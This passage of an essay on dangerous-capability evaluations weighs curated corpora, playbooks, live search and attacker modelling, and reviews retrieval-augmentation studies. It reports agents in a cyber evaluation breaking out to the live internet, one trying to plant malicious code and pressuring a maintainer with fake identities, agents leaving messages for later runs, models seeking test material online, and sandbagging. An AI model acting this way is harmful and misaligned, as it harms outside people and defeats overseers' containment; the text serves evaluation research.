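The models under test may also look for test material themselves. Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models found a way onto the internet while working on a security benchmark in an isolated environment. They identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, as a likely source of information about the benchmark. Keeping a collection private may therefore not be enough to secure it.

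AISI spent "thousands of hours" building its evaluation suites. Building a curated collection for each dangerous field and keeping it up to date would take more time from the same small group of specialists. They might do more to correct a misleading score by using that time to write better tasks or read through failed attempts.

Governments could do some of this work. AISI argues that state-backed evaluators have unique capability and expertise for bringing relevant information into tests of national security risks. A government might also protect a collection better than a small testing company could. But outsiders could not check whether a high score came from the model or from the documents, so the results would lose much of the openness that makes a plain test attractive.

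These hazards are a strong argument against routinely compiling new collections in the most dangerous fields. The argument is much weaker when the material already exists, such as a collection a company built for its own researchers, because leaving it out of the test would not make it any more secret. The hazards are also smaller for general reference works and ordinary software guides, which give an attacker little that a search wouldn't.

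### Live search and sealed collections

A model without a curated corpus can still look things up if the testers give it web access, but this can go badly wrong, as AISI discovered in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 attempts at a security challenge by seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a capable human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters.

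In ten of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

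AISI had no system for watching the evaluation itself, and found out because its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. In some attempts, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge by the intended route. This doesn't fully explain what happened, since agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made changes before resuming. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reports tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of evaluations, and a reassessment of how AISI designs its tests and their environments. By then, AISI was able to resume most of its evaluation work. AISI had also said in the incident report that testers would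 have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

A fixed collection on a sealed system looks better than the live web in several respects. An agent that can reach only a folder can't send messages to strangers. Every model gets the same pages, whereas the live web changes from week to week and somebody may post the solution to a task. Testers also usually want repeated attempts to be independent, but in AISI's case an agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

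A generic harness with live search is plain in the sense that nobody has prepared it for a particular field, but unlike a fixed folder of documents, it doesn't give the same conditions from one year to the next. This is awkward for supporters of a plain set-up, because testers who care most about repeatability must either remove search altogether, which underestimates what anyone with a web browser could do, or provide their own documents.

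The folder is safer only if the system is actually sealed off from the internet. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude was told during an evaluation partner's tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected it. Scientific American points out that the incidents at several companies had different causes, so fixing one kind of error won't prevent the others. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, advises testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting agents' permissions and testing emergency shutdown procedures in advance.

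Isolation also makes a test less realistic. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that some security experts think isolation may hide what models can do. Dan Lahav, the chief executive of the testing company Irregular, has suggested that certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments. Irregular has a stake in the question, since its own configuration errors let models onto the internet, but the point is fair. A sealed folder tests whether a model can use information that someone else has found. An attacker's model may have to find that information first, and it may also find something the curators missed. The folder will also go out of date, and each update will make results somewhat less comparable with earlier ones.

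The better choice probably differs by field. In cybersecurity, an agent with a live connection can do damage during the test, so a sealed set-up has a clear advantage. In biology, an agent that only reads web pages has fewer ways to harm anyone directly, while a curated collection of documents could be dangerous if malicious people obtained it. A closely monitored search of public sources may be safer there, even though search results will vary somewhat between tests.

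## The case for matching the test to a particular attacker

OpenAI's researchers gave gpt-oss-120b biology data that a specialist team could have assembled but a novice probably could not. A third view of domain material is that, because attackers differ in this way, testers should first decide whose misuse they are worried about, then give the model whatever those people could obtain or build, and nothing more.

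In the chart recorder example, a hobbyist has a web search and perhaps the wrong manual, while a repair firm has a collection of scanned manuals and years of its own notes. If the same model succeeds 40% of the time with the hobbyist's material and 80% with the firm's, both scores are correct, and which one matters depends on who the testers have in mind.

The best argument for this approach is that it makes the problem small enough to solve. For users as a whole, the testers' best score is only a lower bound. But let *U*ₐ be the set-ups that one kind of attacker, *a*, could put together. If the testers' own set-ups, *T*, include one at least as good as any of these, then

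max *c*(*s*) over *T* ≥ max *c*(*s*) over *U*ₐ

and the testers have an upper bound on what that attacker could get from the model on those tasks. This may be feasible when the attackers are a few people with little money and no training. It also limits the hazard of compiling sensitive documents, since a test about novices gives specialists no reason to build a collection that no novice could have.

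The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, gives similar advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It says elicitation should reach the level relevant to the test's purpose, which need not be the model's upper limit. Testers should always score answers the same way, but they may vary prompts and settings between models to find out what each one can do.

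### What the European code requires

The European Union has put much of this view into Appendix 3.2 of its code of practice for general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The appendix appears in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Under Appendix 3.2, developers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to avoid under-elicitation and to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers. The examples include scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning, prompt engineering and changes to how much computation the model can use while answering. Developers must also meet two minimum requirements:

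- They must match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario", meaning the attackers in the developer's own account of how serious harm might come about.
- They must match the context in which they expect people to use the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tools.

A developer works out the expected context from the systems it plans or is considering for its model. It also has to count systems people already use with similar models, but only if it knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

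Suppose many people already use a public library of playbooks with a rival's model of about the same ability. A developer that knows this and sells general access to its own model can hardly rule out its users doing the same. The context requirement therefore seems to call for testing with the library. The attacker requirement probably does too, because anyone who can use the model can download the playbooks.

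A private corpus compiled by experts is a harder case. If the developer has never heard of it, the requirement on context doesn't apply. The requirement on attackers applies only if the scenario includes people who could obtain or compile such a corpus. It might therefore count in a scenario about a well-funded team with trained biologists, but it wouldn't in one about a lone novice. The developer would also have to count a corpus it planned to build into its own product, which is close to Adler's point about the specialised versions companies already have in-house.

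All this is interpretation, because the appendix mentions neither playbooks nor document collections. But the code's glossary defines elicitation as technical work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities, so that testers can measure the full range "that can likely be attained". That definition makes it hard for a developer to argue that a corpus doesn't count as elicitation because it supplies something new rather than drawing out what the model already has.

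However, the code treats matching the attacker as a minimum and doesn't adopt the "nothing more" half of the argument. Developers must also apply a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation. A company that tested a novice scenario with better documents than any novice could find would still comply.

### Standing in for the attacker

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, describes elicitation partly as a way to model different attackers. Attackers vary in their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, their domain expertise for writing good prompts and judging the answers, and their computing power for computationally intensive methods, such as having several copies of a model criticise one another.

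A tester can imitate each of these limits to some extent by withholding a scaffold, having a non-specialist write the prompts, or capping computation. Domain documents mainly compensate for missing expertise, and they do so only partly. A hobbyist with the right manual may still not notice that the model has read the wrong column of a voltage table. The institute also warns that current elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a set-up that represents a moderately skilled attacker with one model may not do so with another.

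*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by modifying a model or working with it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts a limit on how dangerously the model itself might behave if something in real use brings out behaviour that the tests didn't. Much of the post is about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

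Whether to test with domain material is mainly a question about human attackers, so it concerns human-bounding elicitation. Better documents do little to solve sandbagging, since a model can deliberately underperform even when it has them.

Redwood Research judges a test for human attackers by whether the testing team is more capable than the people it stands in for. In its example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone-wolf terrorists likely to misuse a model and is probably more skilled. The contractors can't match the whole open-source community, but they can use any better scaffold it publishes, just as the terrorists can.

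This reasoning works well for a public playbook library, which testers can download too. It works less well for documents that circulate privately, because attackers may have them when testers don't. It also holds only while conditions stay the same, so the developer has to repeat the test when methods improve.

Some testers deliberately equip themselves better than the attacker they have in mind. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, assumes an attacker with general scientific literacy and ordinary access to a commercial model, but no domain expertise and no laboratory. Yet its prompts draw on expert-curated benchmarks, so it measures what a novice could get from a model with structured templates. A low score is good evidence about real novices, but a high score is harder to interpret because a novice without the templates might have failed.

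### What the model adds

Even a perfectly matched set-up shows only how well the attacker and the model do together, not how much of that the attacker could have done alone. In the CSIS guide, Musheno explains the difference with ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how hard that point is to reach, regardless of how bad the harm would be. The ladder is whatever the actor can use to get there, such as expertise, money, materials, staff and tools. Most actors already have part of the ladder, and AI may supply some of the missing rungs.

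Musheno wants testers to measure which bottleneck the model removes for that actor, how this changes the speed, scale or reliability of an attack, and which physical obstacles remain. The guide also recommends that US agencies develop tests comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model.

Domain material complicates this comparison because the actor may already have it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that repairers fix 30% of faults without a manual, 60% with one, and 70% with both a manual and a model. Comparing the first figure with the last would credit the model with 40 points. A repairer who already owns the manual gains only ten. If the material is part of the actor's own ladder, it has to be on both sides of the subtraction:

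what the model adds = success with the material and the model − success with the material alone

The same formula can also make the model look more important. An attacker with ten thousand scanned pages in a language they can't read may learn nothing from them without a model, but a great deal with one that can search and translate them. A test without the pages would then miss most of what the model adds.

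NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, likewise recommends comparing a model with the tools attackers already have. It advises testers to get the best performance they can, and to allow for any gap between their resources and an attacker's when they interpret the results. This allowance is a kind of safety margin whose size depends on the particular attacker.

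The CSIS guide gives a biological example of why an attacker's expertise and resources matter. In 2026, researchers used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The researchers were experts with specially fine-tuned models, access to DNA synthesis and a laboratory. Musheno therefore thinks such advances may help a well-resourced laboratory or a capable insider, but finds it hard to argue that they will soon let a novice make a biological weapon.

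Some evaluations exclude experts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) restricts part of its assessment to people who know enough to act on a model's guidance but not enough to manage without it. It sets the upper limit because including more skilled people would count their existing expertise as help from the model. A proper baseline would remove that error without excluding anyone. The restriction also removes the people most likely to have a curated corpus, so results for the remaining group provide little evidence of how dangerous the model would be with such a corpus.

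### Vague attackers

Published descriptions of attackers are often too vague to determine what material a test should include. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. Magic's policy, one of the most specific, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. Other policies used labels such as "well-resourced" without explaining them. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, the two areas Zhang examined. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published no such descriptions.

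The word "well-resourced" doesn't specify whether an attacker has a curated corpus. The European code has a similar gap. Its glossary describes non-state attackers who try to steal model weights as roughly equivalent to ten experienced security professionals with several months, up to a million euros and major infrastructure of their own, but it has no comparable definition for people who misuse a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies on whether their elicitation matches that of attackers, gave one framework 75% on this criterion but called for more detail about the resources it assumed attackers had.

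Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Testers would settle these before the evaluation, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before a trial. This would help with a conflict of interest, because a developer that dislikes a high score could otherwise decide afterwards that the attacker it had in mind would not have had such good documents.

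A precise description of an attacker can still be wrong. NIST acknowledges that testers may be unable to simulate an attacker's time, resources or specialized expertise, and that realistic imitation may be too dangerous or unethical. Imitation gets harder as the attacker's resources grow, and a testing company can't easily find out what documents a state has. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that even extensive evaluations could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

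### Material that changes hands

An attacker's skill may be a poor guide to the corpora and scaffolding they can use, because unskilled people can download what specialists have compiled. A test matched to a particular attacker therefore has to account for what the attacker could obtain as well as what they could build. This requires testers to predict what other people will make and share, which is much harder than judging what a novice can do alone.

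Retesting comes too late once a model's weights are public, so for open-weight models it is safer to assume that unskilled attackers will eventually have whatever skilled people are willing to share. In practice, this assumption brings matching the test to a particular attacker close to the fuller testing that Adler and others want. The two still differ somewhat, because a novice with an expert's documents lacks the expert's judgement and laboratory skills.

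Technical skill is becoming less of a limit too. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found that strong models can build harnesses that raise weaker models' scores, so an attacker who can't write software may still have a purpose-built harness. Testers who describe an attacker as having "low technical skill" therefore also need to state which models the attacker can use, and they will have to revise that description as those models improve.

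## How much retrieval from a curated corpus helps weaker models

Suppose one model scores 50% on a test and a stronger one scores 75%. If a good document collection raises the weaker model's score to 72%, testing it without the collection greatly understates its ability. If the collection raises the score only to 51%, even a small safety margin covers the difference. Researchers have published results close to both cases, many of them in medicine, which has large public collections of questions and documents.

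### Two studies of medical questions

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) reported an early, encouraging result in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. Their benchmark, MIRAGE, has 7,663 multiple-choice questions from five existing sets. Their software, MedRAG, searches PubMed abstracts, textbooks, clinical reference articles and Wikipedia, then gives the model 32 short passages.

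The study's largest relative gain was 18%, for GPT-3.5, which rose from 60.7% to 71.6%, or about 11 points. GPT-4 scored 73.4% without documents, so retrieval brought the weaker model most of the way to the stronger one's score. But GPT-4 also improved with the same documents, to 80.0%. Gains were much smaller for some models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 (three points) and a small medical model (half a point).

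Most of GPT-3.5's improvement came from two question sets about published research. On one of them, PubMedQA, its score rose from 36.0% to 67.4%. These questions have three possible answers, so 36% is little better than guessing. Each question comes from a PubMed abstract, and the search ranked that abstract first about 80% of the time. On the three sets of examination questions, GPT-3.5 gained only 2.3 points on average, and GPT-4 lost 2.2. When GPT-3.5 could search only textbooks, its overall average was lower than with no documents.

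In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) then ran a broader comparison and found much less benefit. They tested five open-weight models, three with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two with 70 or 72 billion, on ten question sets that ranged from licensing examinations to patients' questions on Reddit. Of the four retrieval methods they used, two match words, one matches meanings with embeddings, and one combines both. The four document collections were 16.2 million PubMed abstracts, passages from 18 medical textbooks, and two archives of questions from the public with replies.

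Seven of the question sets call for written answers, which the researchers scored mainly with ROUGE-L. This measure finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and a reference answer, even if other words come in between. If the sequence has *l* words, the model's answer *n* and the reference *m*, the usual form of the score is

ROUGE-L = 100 × 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* = *l*/*n* and *R* = *l*/*m*

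An exact copy of the reference scores 100, while a correct answer in different words may score very low.

Retrieval usually changed the results by no more than one or two points. The largest average gain on the written questions was 1.18 points, from 13.06 to 14.24, for Llama 3.1 8B with the PubMed abstracts. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of documents. The public's questions and answers were nearly as useful as the expert sources.

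The main exception was BioASQ, which has expert-written questions based on PubMed literature. With the PubMed abstracts, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 21.65 to 27.43. Llama 3.1 70B rose more, from 21.93 to 28.98, so retrieval did not help the smaller model catch up even here. This part of the test had only 80 questions, and some of the gain may come from matching the wording of the reference answers, which draw on the same literature. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a model can copy surface details from a passage without giving a more correct answer.

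On multiple-choice questions, the smaller models did worse with retrieved documents. Mistral-7B fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%, depending on the collection. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82.8% to 80.9% at best. The two large models mostly stayed within a couple of points of their original scores, although Llama 3.1 70B dropped about four points with one collection.

### Why the two studies disagree

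The two studies' findings are closer than their headline results suggest. On examination questions, Xiong and colleagues also found that retrieval changed scores by only a few points in either direction, and both studies found large gains where the documents closely matched the questions.

A harder disagreement is over whether models can use good passages. Nourbakhsh and colleagues picked 100 PubMedQA questions for which another model judged that every retrieval method had found enough information. With the retrieved passages, Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 41% to as much as 66%, but Qwen2.5-72B's didn't improve at all. When the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents, Llama's score fell from 66% to 26%. They concluded that models' weak use of evidence is a major bottleneck.

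However, *MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026) tested a Qwen2.5 model of the same size on PubMedQA, and its score rose from 30.9% to 69.2% with eight retrieved passages. The two teams used different search software, prompts and selections of questions, so it isn't clear why their results differ. Li and Zhu also had the model reason and then revise its answer, but in their tests with GPT-3.5 this scored only 5.6 points higher than answering directly. Still, the failure in the larger study can't be a fixed property of the model. A tester who sees no gain from documents should suspect the set-up before concluding that the documents are useless.

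Other features of the 2026 study also limit how far its results generalise. Its models date from 2024, and its software searched only once, before the model began to answer. It also supplied only five passages, though this probably mattered less, because going from five to 50 changed the written-answer scores by less than 0.2 points.

The scores without documents were also surprisingly high. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 80.8% of the questions from one medical entrance examination set, while Xiong and colleagues measured 69.9% for GPT-4 on the same set. The small model may have learned these widely used questions in training, or the two teams may have tested and scored the models differently. If the small model had learned the answers in training, retrieval could not have improved its score much.

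### How much of the gap closes

Retrieval also helped a weaker model on tests outside medicine. For *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built CompactDS, a collection of 380 billion words from filtered web pages, textbooks, research papers, mathematics and forums, and removed passages that closely resembled the test questions. When Llama 3.1 8B searched the collection once per question, its average score across five general benchmarks rose from 48.3% to 55.1%.

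On MMLU Pro, which has difficult questions from 14 subjects, retrieval raised the smaller model's score from 39.8% to 53.1%. Llama 3.3 70B, which has about nine times as many parameters, scored 57.8% without documents, less than five points higher. With the same collection, it scored 65.4%.

The table compares a weaker and a stronger model in each study by their average accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The tests by Lyu and colleagues also include mathematics problems.

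| Study | Weaker model, alone → with documents | Stronger model, alone → with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | GPT-3.5: 60.7 → 71.6 | GPT-4: 73.4 → 80.0 |
| Li and Zhu | GPT-3.5: 62.0 → 71.7 | GPT-4o: 80.2 → 85.2 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B: 48.3 → 55.1 | Llama 3.3 70B: 68.8 → 71.2 |
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues, PubMed abstracts | Llama 3.1 8B: 82.8 → 80.9 | Llama 3.1 70B: 86.4 → 86.9 |

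If only the weaker model gets documents, retrieval closes 85% of the gap between it and the stronger model in the first row, 53% in the second and 33% in the third. If both models get them, it closes 34%, 26% and 21%. In the last row, the gap grows in both cases.

The first set of percentages is better for deciding whether a model crosses a fixed danger threshold, and the second for comparing it with existing models, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling.

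These figures also include gains that an ordinary web search would have produced. On PubMedQA, Li and Zhu's GPT-3.5 scored 36.7% alone, 60.2% with web search and 68.5% with a medical corpus, so the corpus added about 32 points over the bare model but only eight over web search. On questions from the US medical licensing examination, its advantage over web search was less than a point. Lyu and colleagues found that Google Search raised their 8-billion-parameter model's score by three points on average, and CompactDS raised it by nearly four points more than that. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, did equally well with either source on a set of graduate-level science questions. If a model already has a search tool, a curated corpus will probably help it less than the headline results suggest.

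A badly chosen baseline can exaggerate the lift from retrieval even more. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that retrieval raised the relevance of GPT-4o-mini's answers from 0.29 to about 0.7 on a 0-to-1 scale. But they instructed the model to answer only from the documents and to report insufficient evidence if the documents fell short, so it wasn't supposed to answer at all without them.

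CompactDS is also an unusual curated corpus, since automatic filters did most of the selecting and it covers almost every subject. No single source in it gave the 8-billion-parameter model more than about half of the gain from the whole corpus. A narrow collection may do better on a narrow test, but these averages can't show how much better.

### When documents make answers worse

Retrieval can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, measured this by first finding out which questions each model could answer alone. A compressed model with 7 billion parameters knew 18.5% of the answers. With ordinary retrieval, it got 8.0% of the other questions right but lost 51.2% of those it had known. The net effect was

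0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3 points

Even when Pandey supplied a passage that contained the answer, the model got only 14.6% of the unknown questions right.

That figure is probably too pessimistic. The scoring required an exact match, so a correct answer inside a longer sentence counted as wrong. A looser rule would raise the result to about 21%. The passages also came from a sample of roughly 2% of Wikipedia and only had to contain the words of the answer, so some presumably mentioned the right name or date without giving any reason to choose it. Still, a model that already answers many questions correctly has more correct answers to lose, so the calculation is useful for stronger models too.

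*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with much better models. The study asked models to estimate population statistics, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. In a small side experiment, four models were given web search on up to 25 questions from each of four datasets. Search improved the estimate in only 39.8% of the comparisons. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet and by 77% for Gemini Pro. It fell by about half for GPT-5.2, but that change was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that search disrupts models that already know a subject well and modestly helps those with gaps in their knowledge.

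I would not lean heavily on that explanation, one might say, because Claude Sonnet had larger percentage errors than GPT-5.2 in the main experiment.

The statistics also came from raw data and did not appear word for word in published sources, so a search could mostly find only related figures. The search covered the web rather than a curated corpus, and good curation would remove some of these near misses.

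### Agents that search repeatedly

Repeated searching should help with questions that need several documents, but small models often fail to benefit from it. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, found that models with fewer than 4 billion parameters searched less often than larger ones, even though they knew less. They guessed instead, or called the search tool incorrectly.

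The researchers then gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model evidence that a 32-billion-parameter model had found. They report that the smaller model's accuracy rose from 47.9% to 74.7%. The test favored the smaller model because it used only questions that the larger model had answered correctly. But it resembles using a curated folder, where a more capable person or model has already found the right pages.

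Training the small model to search every time also helped. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, its score rose from 42.3 to as much as 58.2, matching an 8-billion-parameter model. On BrowseComp-Plus, a harder test, trained versions of the small model scored about 10, compared with 16 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 21 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 830 difficult questions in which every agent searches the same fixed collection of 100,195 documents. People checked that the collection contains the evidence for each question, and the researchers added many plausible but unhelpful pages.

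With a simple keyword search, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 15.5%, and Search-R1, an open 32-billion-parameter model trained to search, answered 3.9%. A better search method raised GPT-5 to 70.1% and Opus 4 to 36.1%. *CAFE* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model improved only from 4.4% to 7.7% after several stages of training. Even with a well-matched corpus, weak agents still do worse than strong ones when finding the evidence takes persistence.

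Since every agent had the corpus, these results don't show how much it added. They also come mostly from models released in 2025 or earlier. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so many models that count as "weaker" today can presumably search at least as well as GPT-5 did. They may get far more from a corpus than the small models in these studies.

### Retrieval compared with training on the same documents

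Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, compared retrieval with training on the same material. They collected Wikipedia text about events in 2024, after the training data of their three 7-billion-parameter models ended. With the help of other models, they wrote multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score 25%.

Mistral-7B scored 27.6% alone and 65.4% with retrieval. Further training on the raw text raised its score to only 32.0%, while training on questions and answers about the events raised it to 81.3%. The other two models showed the same pattern.

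The last figure should be read with caution because Mistral may have practised questions very close to those on the test. The researchers used different models to write the training and test questions, but both models worked from the same passages. The training on raw text was also limited to a small number of added weights, and more extensive training might have taught the model more.

Earlier work found similar results for training on raw text. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) cites one study in which retrieval was more effective than such training, and another in which retrieval and fine-tuning worked well together. Xiong and colleagues also found that the gains from retrieval and training can add up. Llama 2 scored 50.2% alone, 53.4% with retrieval, 57.0% after another team trained it on medical text, and 60.2% with both, although the training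 text and the retrieved documents were not the same.

Retrieval is the natural place to start for testers who have only a set of documents, but a poor result with retrieval doesn't rule out a better one from well-designed training.

### What this means for dangerous fields

Pandey's calculation can be extended to show why the published gains vary so much. Let *k* be the share of questions a model can answer alone, *m* the chance that the search supplies what it needs for one of the others, and *a* the chance that it then uses the passage correctly. If *h* is the chance that documents spoil an answer it already knew, then

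lift = (1 − *k*) × *m* × *a* − *k* × *h*

To illustrate with invented numbers, a model that can answer 85% of an examination's questions without retrieval might have *m* = 0.3, *a* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.04, which gives a lift of about 0.2 percentage points. A model that can answer only 20% of the questions on a specialised subject, but has an excellent corpus, might have *m* = 0.9 with the same *a* and *h*, which gives a lift of almost 57 points. Retrieval helps most when the model lacks the knowledge, the corpus contains it, and the model can use the retrieved text.

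Medical exams are a poor guide to how much retrieval helps in fields that models know much less about. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) notes that frontier models have already learned a great deal of medicine and can answer many questions from memory. By contrast, a developer that filters hazardous text out of its training data is trying to keep its model from learning that material.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models without such text and found that the models could still use the information when it was supplied. Tse and colleagues warn about this weakness. The finding does not show how large the effect would be for a real user, who would first have to obtain suitable documents, or whether better answers would lead to more harm.

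### An experiment that would settle more of the question

Researchers could measure the lift in a harmless but specialised field, such as the repair of old laboratory instruments. Specialists would write realistic tasks from their own experience without looking at the document collection, so that the corpus wouldn't match the test by design. The models should include current open-weight ones as well as the best closed ones, and each should attempt every task several times under four conditions:

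- alone;
- in a generic harness with web search;
- in the same harness with the curated corpus added;
- in the same harness with the relevant pages placed directly in front of it.

The difference between the second and third conditions would show how much curation helps. If the model did much better in the fourth condition than in the third, that would mean it has trouble finding the right pages. If it did poorly even in the fourth, that would mean it has trouble using them. Researchers could also imitate data filtering safely by comparing two otherwise similar models, only one of them trained on text about the field.

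If the corpus added only a point or two beyond web search, even for models that lacked the knowledge, testers could reasonably leave it out and rely on a margin. If it added 10 or 20 points for models just below a threshold, a test without it would be misleading. Testers should also give the stronger models the same corpus. Otherwise, the results wouldn't show whether the weaker models had caught up or all the models had improved together.

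## How much playbooks and reference wikis help weaker models

A model can have all the facts it needs and still go about a task badly. Playbooks are meant to prevent this by telling the model how to proceed. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much they help by running the same agents on the same tasks with and without them.

### The SkillsBench experiment

The February 2026 version of the benchmark has 84 evaluated tasks in 11 fields, including finance, manufacturing and cybersecurity. Each task would take a human specialist from less than an hour to more than four hours. The agent works in an isolated software environment until it finishes or runs out of time. A script then grades the result as pass or fail.

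Li and colleagues tested seven pairs of model and harness in 7,308 valid runs, under three conditions:

- **No playbook:** the agent gets only the task instructions.
- **Curated playbook:** the agent also gets a folder of guidance from human contributors, sometimes with scripts and worked examples. The instructions don't mention the playbooks, so the agent has to notice and open them itself.
- **Self-written playbook:** the agent writes its own guidance before it attempts the task. The two Gemini models did not take part, because their harness did not support this condition.

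If a playbook contained the answer, the benchmark would measure little more than copying. Playbooks therefore could not include file names or numbers from the task, exact commands that solve it, or references to its tests. Each playbook also had to apply to a class of tasks. An AI agent screened submissions for leaks, and human reviewers looked for other shortcuts, such as a way to read the answers from the test files.

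The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model passed.

| Model | No playbook | Curated playbook | Self-written playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.3 | 48.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.6 | 44.7 | 25.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6 | 44.5 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.6 | 41.2 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.0 | 45.3 | 21.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3 | 31.8 | 15.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 27.7 | 11.0 |
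| Mean | 24.3 | 40.6 | 21.0 |

Curated playbooks raised the average score by 16.2 points. One figure caption in the paper gives 12.66, but the seven rows average 16.2. The same caption swaps the number of contributors with the number of tasks they submitted, so 12.66 may be a mistake too. The five models that wrote their own playbooks scored 1.3 points lower on average than they did with none.

The gain varied widely between fields. Scores rose from 20.8% to 44.0% in cybersecurity and from 23.1% to 44.9% in natural science, but by only 4.5 points in software engineering, which models presumably learn a lot about in training. Most of the cybersecurity tasks are defensive, such as repairing known flaws or detecting intrusions. They are therefore weak evidence of how much a playbook would help an attacker, even though cybersecurity sounds like the field closest to what dangerous capability evaluations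 cover.

Playbooks made results worse on 16 of the 84 tasks, in one case by 39.3 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the guidance may conflict with what a model already does well, or complicate it unnecessarily.

### Weaker and stronger models

Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the experiment, scored 27.7% with playbooks. Without them, Opus 4.5 scored 22.0% and Opus 4.6 scored 30.6%. Giving playbooks only to Haiku closed 85% of its gap with Opus 4.6, but giving them to both models narrowed the gap only from 19.6 points to 16.8. Haiku's gap with Opus 4.5 grew from 11.0 points to 17.6 when both had playbooks, because Opus 4.5 gained 23.3 points from them and Haiku gained 16.7.

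Because a strong model has less room to gain points, Li and colleagues also report normalized gain, a measure from physics education research. It gives the share of the possible improvement that a model achieved:

*g* = (with − without) / (1 − without)

For Haiku, the normalized gain is (0.277 − 0.110) / (1 − 0.110) = 0.167 / 0.890, or about 18.8%. For Opus 4.5 it is 29.9%, so Opus 4.5 benefited more on either measure. Normalized gain can mislead too, because a rise from 90% to 95% counts the same as one from 10% to 55%. A tester checking whether a model crosses a fixed threshold needs the score itself.

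The SkillsBench team released a revised benchmark in June 2026. According to the lead author's announcement, reposted by onusoz (2026), the team checked every task to remove errors in the earlier version. BenchFlow's *SkillsBench v1.1* has 87 tasks, with another 14 set aside because they need outside accounts or don't work with the standard set-up.

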